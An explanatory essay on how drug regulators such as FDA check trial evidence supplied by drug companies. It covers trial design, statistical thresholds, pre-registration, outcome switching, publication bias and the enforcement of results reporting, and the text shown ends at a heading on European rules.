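# How drug regulators check evidence supplied by drug companies, and what carries over to AI developers

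## Why regulators decide on the company's own data

Drug regulators are government agencies that decide which medicines companies may sell, and for which illnesses. In the United States the agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); in the European Union it is the European Medicines Agency. They employ physicians, statisticians, chemists and inspectors, but they seldom test new drugs on patients themselves. The company that wants to sell the drug, called the *sponsor*, plans the trials, pays for them, hires the people who run them, analyses the results and sends the file to the agency, whose staff look for reasons to doubt it. Regulators have spent more than eighty years building checks on evidence from companies with a stake in the result. AI companies pose a similar problem because they supply much of the evidence about what their own models can do.

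### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug begins with laboratory and animal work, and most candidates go no further. Before giving one to a person, the sponsor must send FDA an investigational new drug application. It contains the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details, any earlier human data and the *protocol*, the written plan of a trial, fixed before the trial starts. Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Food and Drugs*, the trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application. FDA can block it with a "clinical hold" if participants would face unreasonable risk, and can impose a hold at any later time. An institutional review board, a panel of scientists and lay people at a hospital or research institution, must also approve the protocol and make sure that participants know the risks and consent.

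Testing in people then has three phases. According to FDA, phase 1 usually enrols 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and looks for side effects and for how the body processes the drug. Phase 2 enrols from a few dozen to about 300 patients and gives a preliminary idea of whether the drug works. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to about 3,000 and takes one to four years. The approval decision rests mainly on *pivotal trials*, which are usually phase 3 trials. FDA's *Step 3*, a page for patients, says that about 70% of drugs move on after phase 1, a third after phase 2 and 25 to 30% after phase 3. At those rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

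The sponsor makes most of the choices in its trials. FDA staff usually meet the sponsor after phase 2 to discuss the design of the large trials, but the sponsor need not take their suggestions, and the agency says it allows "wide latitude" in design. The doctors who treat the participants work at hospitals and clinics under agreements with the sponsor. Many sponsors hire a contract research organisation to run their trials day to day. The sponsor's statisticians then analyse the data, and its staff write a *clinical study report* for each trial, often thousands of pages long.

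All of this goes into the new drug application, which must contain "full reports" of the safety and effectiveness studies, along with the drug's composition, manufacture and proposed label. FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. It aims to act on at least 90% of standard applications within ten months of receiving them, and within six months for priority applications, under a law that also makes companies pay fees for the review. A team from several disciplines reviews the application. At a 1999 Institute of Medicine workshop reported in *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), an FDA official said that clinical and statistical reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time checking whether the data were valid.

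The rules for refusal put the burden of proof on the applicant. FDA must refuse a drug if the results show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. It must also refuse if the tests were inadequate, if it has too little information to judge, or if the proposed label is misleading.

### How a trial isolates the drug's effect

Patients can get better, or seem to, for reasons other than the drug. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations that FDA applies to trials, requires a trial to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation, each of which has a standard remedy.

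Because an illness can change on its own, a trial needs a control group of patients who do not get the drug but are followed over the same weeks. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike at the start, so a computer assigns each participant to a group by chance. This *randomisation* prevents doctors and patients from steering the healthier people towards the drug. The control group takes a *placebo*, an inactive copy of the drug, because believing in a treatment can itself bring improvement. Where a treatment already exists, the control group may get that instead. Trials also use *blinding*, which means that neither the participants nor the staff who assess them know who is taking what. Otherwise, a doctor who hopes that the drug works might score a borderline patient as improved.

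Even in a fair comparison, one group can do better by luck. Suppose that 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo, and that 60 recover in the first group and 45 in the second. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear in about 17 of every 1,000 such trials. That proportion is the *p-value*. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 25 in 1,000, so this trial succeeds. If 55 patients had recovered on the drug instead of 60, the p-value would have been about 79 in 1,000 and the trial would have failed. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the drug is useless. The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose in advance which comparison would count.

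### The 1938 and 1962 laws

The United States adopted this system after two disasters. A 1906 law required little more of drug makers than accurate labels. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. No law had required it to test the product for safety. Congress then passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to apply to FDA before selling a new drug and let FDA keep the drug off the market if the evidence of safety fell short. Companies still did not have to prove that a drug worked. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit described how one drug, Lutrexin, was cleared in 1952, when the law required evidence only of safety.

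The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. An FDA reviewer had held up the American application. Although thalidomide was a failure of safety, the best-known result of the 1962 amendments was a rule about effectiveness. FDA now had to refuse any drug without "substantial evidence" that it would do what its label claimed, and to withdraw older drugs that failed the same test. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about products containing citrus bioflavonoids, sold for fragile blood vessels. Expert panels had found no proof that they worked. When FDA moved to withdraw them, the maker sued for an exemption and submitted no adequate trials.

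The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug works as labelled. It does not require the experts who run the studies to be independent of the company.

FDA long took the plural "investigations" in the statute to mean at least two trials. An inert substance has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial at the usual threshold, but only a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two, because it must be "lucky twice" (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Since 1997 the statute has also let FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on the drug's mechanism or on a related illness. This exception has become the common case. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues,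 2026) found that 59.1% of the new drugs approved in 2016 rested on three or more trials, while 69.4% of those approved in 2024 rested on one.

Prasad and Makary were senior FDA officials when they announced that one trial would be the new default. They argued that two trials made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked, and that modern biology gives other reasons for confidence. Both have since left the agency. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft from June, explains how a sponsor can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence. According to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026), an analysis for companies, the draft treats that approach as routine but does not explicitly endorse a one-trial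 default.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 drugs entering phase 3 work and that a trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. If approval requires one successful trial, 27 working drugs pass along with about two that don't work, so roughly one success in sixteen is a mistake. Requiring two trials reduces the mistakes to about one in 550 but rejects nearly three more working drugs. Confirmatory evidence would narrow the difference. Errors due to chance are therefore manageable under either rule. But these figures assume an honest trial with a fair design, and Prasad and Makary themselves concede that with a poor control group or an analysis plan written after the fact, "two, three, or four studies" can all give the wrong answer.

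### For and against trials run by the sponsor

The simplest argument for having companies supply the data is that trials are expensive. Prasad and Makary cite estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, and the company that stands to profit pays, including for the drugs that fail. The company also knows the product, because its chemists made it and its toxicologists know which doses harmed animals. The law gives companies another reason to invest. When a company runs new trials that prove essential to approving a further use of an already approved drug, a rival relying on them generally has to wait three years. The company can still lose, because FDA can refuse the drug and must withdraw an approval if it finds an untrue statement of a material fact in the application.

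However, the company gains if the evidence favours its drug. It picks the dose, the patients, the comparison and the length of the trial, and it sees every result before the agency does. Narayan and colleagues cite research finding that industry-funded trials more often favoured the funder's product. That pattern does not prove distortion, since a sensible company takes its most promising drugs into expensive trials. But a company can also bias a trial without breaking any rule. Prasad and Makary acknowledge that FDA has been criticised for letting manufacturers compare new drugs with control drugs that American patients no longer use.

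Public bodies could run the trials instead, because the statute lets "any person" file an application and FDA counts research institutions among sponsors, but they rarely do. For drugs approved in 2024, Narayan and colleagues found that industry funded 80.4% of the registered studies and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, funded 0.3%. For drugs approved in 2016, the figures were 44.6% and 3%. Part of the difference may arise because the count includes every registered study of a drug, and universities have had eight more years to start studies of the 2016 drugs.

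The expense probably explains most of this. Suppose a government paid for one pivotal trial for each of 50 new drugs a year. If only 25 to 30% of drugs succeed in phase 3, it would have to fund three or four trials for each approval, or somewhere between $5 billion and $30 billion a year. Congress appropriated less than $4 billion for the whole FDA in 2025. Taxpayers would also bear the losses on failed drugs while patent holders kept the profits on the rest. Narayan and colleagues suggest a smaller step, either independent replication of industry trials or a requirement that applications include some publicly funded data. Sponsors would still control most of the evidence, and regulators would still need ways to check it.

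### Three ways the evidence can mislead

A sponsor can withhold results. If it ran ten trials of an inert drug and showed only the best two, the chance that at least two came out favourable would be about 246 in 10,000. That is almost exactly the error rate of a single honest trial, so requiring two favourable trials would give almost no extra protection. FDA is entitled to full reports, but doctors who rely on medical journals see only the results that someone chose to publish. The remedy is *registration*, the public posting of a trial and its planned outcomes before it enrols patients, together with a duty to report the results afterwards.

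A company can mislead more subtly through its analysis, because every number in it can be true. It may switch to a different measure of success once the results are in, leave out participants who dropped out, or sort harms into categories so small that none looks alarming. An analyst who tests an inert drug on 20 unrelated measures has about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" benefit. In a real trial the chance would be lower, because measures taken on the same patients overlap. Regulators therefore have the company name the *primary outcome*, the one measure on which the trial succeeds or fails, and fix its *statistical analysis plan* before anyone sees the results by group. They can also use the *participant-level data*, the records of each person in the trial, to redo the analysis and search for harms that the company's summary leaves out.

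The data themselves may be false. A clinic can invent patients, enrol people who do not qualify or fill in measurements that nobody took, and the sponsor may be responsible or may have been deceived. Reanalysing the data may not expose a skilled forgery, so FDA sends inspectors to compare the submitted data with the original records at the clinic.

These checks miss some problems, and some harms are too rare for any of them to catch. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a three-in-four chance of including no such injury. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm after approval. Patients who sue in the US can also obtain documents that were not in the application through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant internal documents.

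## Fixing the questions before the results are known

A trial produces many more results than the company needs. Suppose patients in a depression trial take one of two doses or a placebo, and fill in four questionnaires at each of three visits. That gives 24 comparisons with placebo. If the company can look at all 24 before choosing which one counts as the main result, an ineffective drug has a good chance of passing. Regulators therefore want the company to commit to its main comparison before anyone knows the results.

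### The arithmetic of unplanned choices

Researchers usually test at the "5% level", which gives an inert drug a 5% chance of looking different from placebo, split equally between looking better and looking worse. Each test avoids a false finding with probability 0.95, so the chance of at least one "significant" result in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95^k. A false sign of harm does not get a drug approved, so FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only false benefits, and the formula becomes 1 − 0.975^k.

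| Independent tests of an inert drug | Chance of at least one significant difference, better or worse | Chance of at least one significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |

If the 24 comparisons in the depression trial were independent, the chance of finding at least one false benefit would be about 45%. They overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 2.5%.

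A company that wants to claim success on any of ten outcomes can divide the threshold by ten and test each at 0.25%, which keeps the total risk of a false positive within 2.5%. The trial must then be larger, because each outcome needs stronger evidence. Alternatively, the company can rank its outcomes and test them in order, stopping at the first failure. An inert drug then reaches the second test only if it passes the first by chance. Both methods work only if the company fixes the list or the order beforehand.

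### What the plan must fix

If a trial's *primary outcome* is defined only as "improvement in depression", the company can still choose the questionnaire, the week of measurement, and whether to compare average scores or the share of patients whose scores halved. The definition needs to specify all three.

The sponsor also works out how many patients it needs. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 45% to 60%, a trial with 100 patients in each group will detect the difference only a little more than half the time. With about 230 in each group, it will detect it nine times in ten. Without a fixed number, the sponsor could keep adding patients and testing until the result was statistically significant, which would eventually happen even if the drug had no effect.

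Analysts sometimes have good reason to look at a trial's data early, for instance to stop the trial if the drug is clearly saving lives. But if they test a drug that has no effect at the 5% level after each fifth of the patients, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. The plan therefore states how often analysts will look and how strong the evidence must be each time, usually much stronger at an early look than at the end.

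Another question to settle in advance is which patients to count. Suppose 45 of 100 patients recover on the drug and 45 of 100 recover on placebo, but side effects cause 20 patients to stop taking the drug before they get better. An analyst who counts only the patients who finished will report a recovery rate of 56% (45 of 80) on the drug, against 45% on placebo. The drug looks better only because the analysis leaves out patients who stopped taking it before recovering. An *intention-to-treat analysis* prevents this by counting every participant in the group to which they were randomly assigned.

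That rule requires a result for each of the 20 who left, and some may never come back to be measured. The analyst might count them as failures, use their last known score or estimate a score from similar patients. Each method has defenders, and they can give different results, so the company has to choose one before it knows which favours the drug.

The sponsor records these choices in three documents. The protocol describes the whole trial and outlines the analysis, the statistical analysis plan specifies the exact calculations, and the registry entry is a short, dated public summary. Under a standard that medical journals adopted in 2005, the entry has 20 fields, including the target number of patients and the primary outcome and when it is measured. No field covers stopping rules, missing data or which patients to include in the analysis. An outsider can therefore check the primary outcome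 against the registry, but needs the other two documents to check most of the analysis.

### How registration came about

In 1997, Congress ordered the creation of a public registry for trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened on February 29, 2000. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000), it then held over 4,000 studies, most of them sponsored by NIH, and companies' trials were to be added later that year.

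Four years later, registries still held only a small proportion of trials. In September 2004 the editors of 11 medical journals, acting as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), announced that they would consider publishing a trial only if its researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials starting after July 1, 2005, and researchers with trials already under way had until September 13 to register them.

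Some companies registered their trials but disclosed little about them. De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (*Update on Trials Registration*, 2005) complained that certain company entries gave the drug's name as "investigational drug", although US law required the actual name. The editors said they would treat entries with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. They exempted early safety trials and reserved the option to judge small exploratory trials case by case.

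The editors could refuse to publish a trial but had no power over a company that did not want to publish. In 2007 Congress extended the legal duty to register trials beyond those for serious illnesses and required sponsors of certain trials to post their results. The law also set penalties for failing to register, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*, the registry's own account.

### Large heart trials before and after 2000

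If researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the results, registration should have reduced the share of successful trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a fall in trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the part of NIH that pays for heart research. They examined all 55 large trials of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

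Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that these trials could have reported a success if they had not declared a primary outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations. Tougher comparisons in newer trials seemed an unlikely cause, because the share using a placebo hardly changed (60% before, 64% after). Journals becoming more willing to print disappointing results also seemed unlikely to explain the change, because researchers had published nearly all trials of this size in both periods. Company influence would have pushed the results the other way. They found two explanations harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also been directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas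 outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials that Kaplan and Irvin list began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov did not yet exist, and only one of those 18 found a benefit. Registration cannot have made these researchers choose an outcome at the start. It may still have stopped them from swapping it at the end, but the fall in success rates could equally reflect better planning during the 1990s. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the study cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for company trials. Low success rates are common in very large trials anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them and found that 33 had a primary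 result significantly in favour of the treatment.

### Outcomes that change between the registry and the paper

Registration works only if someone compares the entry with the published paper. ClinicalTrials.gov makes this possible by keeping dated earlier versions of each entry. The checker finds out when the trial began, opens the last version from before that date and notes the primary outcome, including how and when the researchers planned to measure it. The checker then looks for that outcome in the paper. It may be missing, listed as a secondary outcome or measured at a different week, with a new outcome in its place. Finally, the checker looks for whether the researchers disclosed any change.

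When checking a paper against its trial's registry entry, the current version of the entry is the wrong one to use, because the sponsor may have edited it to match the paper. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* compared papers with the outcome that the registry labels "original". That is stricter than using the version in place when the first patient enrolled, since a sponsor may properly change the outcome before then.

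In 2015 a team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine compared the outcomes reported in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with the outcomes specified in advance (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). The team found a protocol from before the trial for 29 of the 67 trials and used the registry for the rest. They judged each paper by CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that lets researchers change an outcome as long as they say so. All five journals were on CONSORT's official list of endorsers.

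Fifty-eight of the 67 papers broke the guidelines. This count makes the problem look worse than it is because it includes secondary outcomes, of which a typical trial had about a dozen. Primary outcomes were reported more accurately, with 76% correct, although 13 trials left out at least one. On average, each paper also included 5.4 new outcomes that were not declared as new.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average of 150 days, and generally left the trial's authors to reply. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the Oxford team between one and seven hours per trial. They and *JAMA*'s editors also said they lacked space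 for all the planned outcomes, though their papers included unplanned ones. *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in registry entries mainly the responsibility of the people who run the registries.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong and that planning in advance was "not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to let researchers change outcomes, but not to let them leave the changes undeclared. The Oxford team added two outcomes to its own study after starting it, and declared both.

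Even an expert can miss a switched outcome. The researchers in one hepatitis C trial had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after the end of a 12-week course of treatment. The *New England Journal*'s editors told journalists that the paper did report this, but the week-four figure they pointed to came from the fourth week of treatment.

Other reviews have found the same problem. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 earlier studies of this kind. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in half the trials. More recent work suggests little improvement. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major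 discrepancy in 26.7% of trials in digestive and liver disease, most often a change in the time of measurement. Researchers also seldom explain the changes. In *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials*, 222 of 466 papers departed wholly or partly from the registered primary outcome, and only four gave a specific reason.

These switches mislead doctors more than they mislead FDA, whose reviewers have the protocol and can see what the company promised.

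### What registration cannot catch

Some registry entries cannot be used to check whether a trial changed its primary outcome. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* examined 559 published trials. Of these, 92 were registered only after the study was complete, another 74 had entries with no clear primary outcome, and four had no entry at all. Of the remaining 389, which could be checked, 130 had changed a primary outcome. A company that wants to choose its outcome late can therefore hide this more easily by registering late or vaguely than by registering properly and then switching.

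The dates show when a sponsor changed an entry, but not whether anyone had seen the results by then. A change halfway through a trial may be a sensible response to outside research, or it may follow a leak of the trial's early results.

A registry also doesn't judge whether the plan is any good. A company can register a trial with a weak comparison drug, run it for too few weeks to reveal harm, report exactly what it promised, and still pass every check described so far. For pivotal trials, FDA offers a review of the design, called a *special protocol assessment*. The procedure dates from the same 1997 law as the registry, and FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) sets out how it works.

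The sponsor sends FDA the protocol before the trial begins, along with specific questions. It has to justify the dose, the choice of patients and the control group, define the outcomes, and explain how it will limit false positives, handle missing data and conduct any early analyses of the data. FDA aims to answer within 45 days. Its reviewers concentrate on the features that would affect approval and do not check every line. As with FDA's other advice on design, the sponsor need not follow the advice, but it then risks being refused approval later.

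Once a trial has started, FDA can abandon a design it has agreed with the company only if the company consents in writing or a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug has come to light. The company loses this protection if it changes the outcome being measured or the type of patient on its own. The agreement does not guarantee approval or settle whether one trial will be enough. By the end of 2016, FDA's drug centre had made more than 1,000 such agreements and withdrawn fewer than 1% of them.

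One of the withdrawals concerned ANCHOR, a trial of the fish-oil pill Vascepa in patients already taking statins. FDA had agreed to a design in which the primary outcome was the change in triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It withdrew the agreement in October 2013 because, as BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* explains, it no longer thought that lower triglycerides were enough to show a lower risk of heart disease in these patients. Amarin, which makes the pill, had fixed the trial's question in advance with FDA's approval, but the question turned out to be the wrong one. Amarin appealed, but by September 2014 FDA had decided not to reinstate the agreement, according to The Pink Sheet's *Amarin Adrift* (2014).

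## Getting every trial's results reported

Registration lets outsiders know that a trial exists, but not what it found. If researchers publish successful trials more often than failures, anyone who relies on published trials will think the drug is better than it is. This is called *publication bias*, and it can happen without anyone falsifying data. A company may shelve a disappointing trial, a professor may never write it up, or a journal may reject it.

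Publication bias exaggerates the benefit even of a drug that works. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 45% to 50%, and researchers run 20 trials of it, each with 100 patients on the drug and 100 on placebo. Only about two of the 20 would find a significant benefit, because trials this small usually miss such a small effect. With groups of 100, a gap has to be about 14 percentage points to be significant, so a doctor who read only those two trials would think the drug's benefit was almost three times as large as it is.

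### Antidepressants in FDA's files and in the journals

Measuring publication bias requires a list of trials that includes the unpublished ones. FDA has such a list for the drugs it approves, and it releases many of its reviewers' assessments. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked as an FDA reviewer, realized that he could compare these assessments with what the journals had published.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, collected FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004, covering 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, they noted whether FDA had judged the result positive, then looked for a matching journal article.

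FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and researchers published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in articles that presented them as successes, and three appeared in articles that did not. Someone who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while FDA counted 38 in 74 (51%).

The 11 recast trials were also cases of outcome switching, and nine of the articles left out the failed primary result altogether.

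The team then calculated each drug's *effect size*, which is the gap between drug and placebo divided by the typical spread of patients' scores. Across all 12 drugs, it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an exaggeration of about a third. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69%.

All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner's team pooled FDA's data, so the missing trials had not hidden a useless drug. FDA had seen the failed trials. As with switched outcomes, the people misled were doctors and patients, who were weighing a modest benefit against side effects or another treatment. The team could not tell how often companies had withheld trials and how often journals had rejected them.

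In 2022 Turner and other colleagues repeated the exercise for four newer antidepressants, approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Of these, published | 37 | 15 |
| Trials FDA judged negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, unpublished | 22 | 6 |
| Of these, published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Of these, published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
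| Effect size in FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Nearly half of the newer drugs' unsuccessful trials were published as unsuccessful, compared with one in twelve of the older drugs'. Chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference. But journals had begun to require registration and Congress had passed its 2007 law in the meantime, so the comparison can't show which of them helped, if either did. Even for the newer drugs, eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials were either missing from the journals or made to look successful.

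### Reboxetine

Missing trials can do more damage when the body deciding about a drug has no right to see them. Several European countries approved reboxetine, an antidepressant sold by Pfizer, in the late 1990s, although FDA never did. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which advises the public health insurance system on the benefits of treatments, later began assessing it. Pfizer did not supply all its data at first, but it handed over most of the rest after the institute said publicly that it could not judge the drug without them.

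*Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) reports what the institute's researchers found in 13 trials with 4,098 patients. Data on 74% of those patients had never been published. In the published trials, reboxetine looked better than placebo. With all the trials included, it was not significantly better than placebo and did worse than the most widely used class of antidepressants, and more patients reported side effects on it than on placebo. The published data had overstated its advantage over placebo by up to 115%.

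In Turner's study, publication bias made effective drugs look about a third better than they were, but here it made a drug with no demonstrable benefit look effective. The institute found out only because it knew that trials were missing and had enough public standing to embarrass the company.

### What US law requires

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to post trial results. *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a guide from the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the steps.

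The duty to report results applies to controlled trials of drugs and medical devices that FDA regulates, but not to phase 1 trials or small tests of whether a device is feasible. A trial counts as controlled even if it only compares patients with their own condition at the start. The trial must also have a link to the United States, such as a site there, an investigational new drug application, or a product made there and exported for the study. The sponsor is responsible for reporting unless it passes that duty to the lead researcher.

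Results are due on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers examine or treat the last patient for the primary outcome. They are due even if the trial stops early. The sponsor submits tables rather than an article. According to *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026), the tables cover how many participants entered and left the trial, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes, and the *adverse events*, meaning any harms that participants suffered, whether or not the drug caused them. The results don't need a journal editor's approval, so a sponsor can't blame a missing entry on rejection.

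A sponsor can delay reporting for up to two more years by certifying, before the deadline, that the product is not yet approved or that the company is seeking approval for a new use. The delay ends earlier if, for example, FDA approves the product. A company can therefore lawfully keep the results of a failed trial off the registry for three years while it decides whether to continue with the drug. Sponsors can also ask for an extension for "good cause", such as a natural disaster at a trial site or the need to protect data that researchers are still collecting. In extraordinary circumstances, they can ask for a complete waiver.

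The government took nine years to write the detailed rule, which it published in September 2016. The rule extended the duty to report results to trials of products that FDA had never approved, which include many of the failures. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a tracker run by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, the law effectively applied only to trials due after January 2018.

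When results are overdue, FDA can send a "pre-notice", which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. FDA then checks the registry again (Clinical Research News, *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results*, 2020). If the results are still missing, it publishes a Notice of Noncompliance and allows another 30 days before it can seek a fine. The maximum fine was originally $10,000, plus $10,000 for each further day, and Gottfried puts the daily maximum in 2026 at $15,107. FDA can also ask a court for an order or refer the case for prosecution, and NIH can withhold research grants.

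At the 2026 rate, a sponsor that ignored a formal notice for a year would owe up to about $5.5 million. That would hurt a university hospital or a small company, but a large company with a valuable drug could afford it, since it is less than a fifth of Prasad and Makary's lowest estimate of the cost of a single pivotal trial.

### How many sponsors comply

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and 64% in total, and the rate was not improving. Companies did better than universities and hospitals.

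Six years later, in April 2026, FDA announced that by its own count, 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to fall under the law had no results on the registry (FDA, 2026). On March 30 it had sent messages asking more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for more than 3,000 trials, to comply voluntarily. Some of the trials had public funding.

FDA's 29.6% may be an improvement on the 36% still missing in DeVito's study, but the two figures are hard to compare. King & Spalding point out that FDA did not disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested drugs and how many tested devices. Sponsors of older trials have also had more time to report late. If the 3,000 trials make up the 29.6%, FDA looked at roughly 10,000.

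Before the March messages, FDA had pursued very few sponsors over unreported results. Fierce Biotech's *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies* counted 232 pre-notices in 13 years, or about 18 a year, and eight formal notices since 2021. The table of formal notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists five companies, a foundation and two individual doctors. None is a large drug maker, and the table shows no fines against any of them. One notice went to Acceleron over a trial that began in 2012 and tested a now-abandoned cancer drug.

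*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported on November 25 that FDA had sent letters in October to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. If these are formal notices and FDA sent no others in between, the total is now ten.

### Why FDA has seldom gone further

Part of the explanation is that FDA treats the fine as a last resort. It sends the formal notice only to sponsors that have ignored a private warning. Under its guidance, as summarised by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), it also considers whether the sponsor has since corrected the problem. Most sponsors do correct it. The student-led campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) criticised FDA for never fining anyone, but found that its notices were "highly successful". Once a sponsor has posted its results after a warning, the public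 has what the law was meant to produce, and a fine would do little except deter others.

This supports FDA's decision not to fine the few sponsors it warned, but makes it harder to understand why FDA warned so few. If a letter usually works and costs little to send, FDA should have sent more than 18 a year while thousands of results were missing. Sponsors could also see that they were unlikely to hear from FDA. Even if all eight formal notices had concerned trials on the March list, they would have covered fewer than three in every 1,000 of those trials.

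Identifying violators is also harder than it looks. Anyone can see a missing entry, but before FDA can accuse a sponsor, it has to establish that the law covers the trial and that the sponsor has no valid extension. An FDA compliance official explained in a 2021 talk, reported by Chapman, that the job is split between two agencies, since NIH runs the registry while FDA has the main power to enforce the rules. Clinical Research News reported that FDA would concentrate on sponsors with a pattern of violations and on trials with several problems at once. None of this explains a rate of 18 a year, because FDA's March messages went to 2,200 sponsors at once, asking for cooperation instead of alleging a violation.

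For years FDA also kept its pre-notices private, so a sponsor could ignore one without the public knowing. UAEM petitioned the agency to publish them, arguing that publicity would make enforcement more effective, and FDA (2024) replied that it took its enforcement role seriously. According to King & Spalding, FDA's website listed all 232 recipients by April 2026. By then the agency had also begun publishing its drug rejection letters, and BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* describes the March messages as part of the same campaign.

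Critics and sponsors disagree about why results go missing. When he announced the messages, Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, said companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Lawyers who advise sponsors point to administrative problems. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) lists poor tracking of deadlines, slow data cleaning, and bad coordination between sponsors, contractors and hospitals.

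FDA's count can't show why results are missing, because nobody can tell from an empty entry whether the result was unfavourable. DeVito's finding that companies complied more often than universities suggests that disorganisation is a large part of the reason, since academics usually have less money at stake. But Turner's team did know the hidden results, and found that one of 38 positive trials was unpublished, compared with 22 of the other 36. Disorganisation alone would not produce such a large difference. It probably explains many of the late entries on the registry, while the motive to hide bad news matters most for trials with commercial stakes.

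Unreported results may also hurt a company in court. Gottfried, who writes for a law firm that defends companies, warns that patients who sue could cite missing results as evidence that the company concealed harms, even if FDA never fined it.

### The European rules

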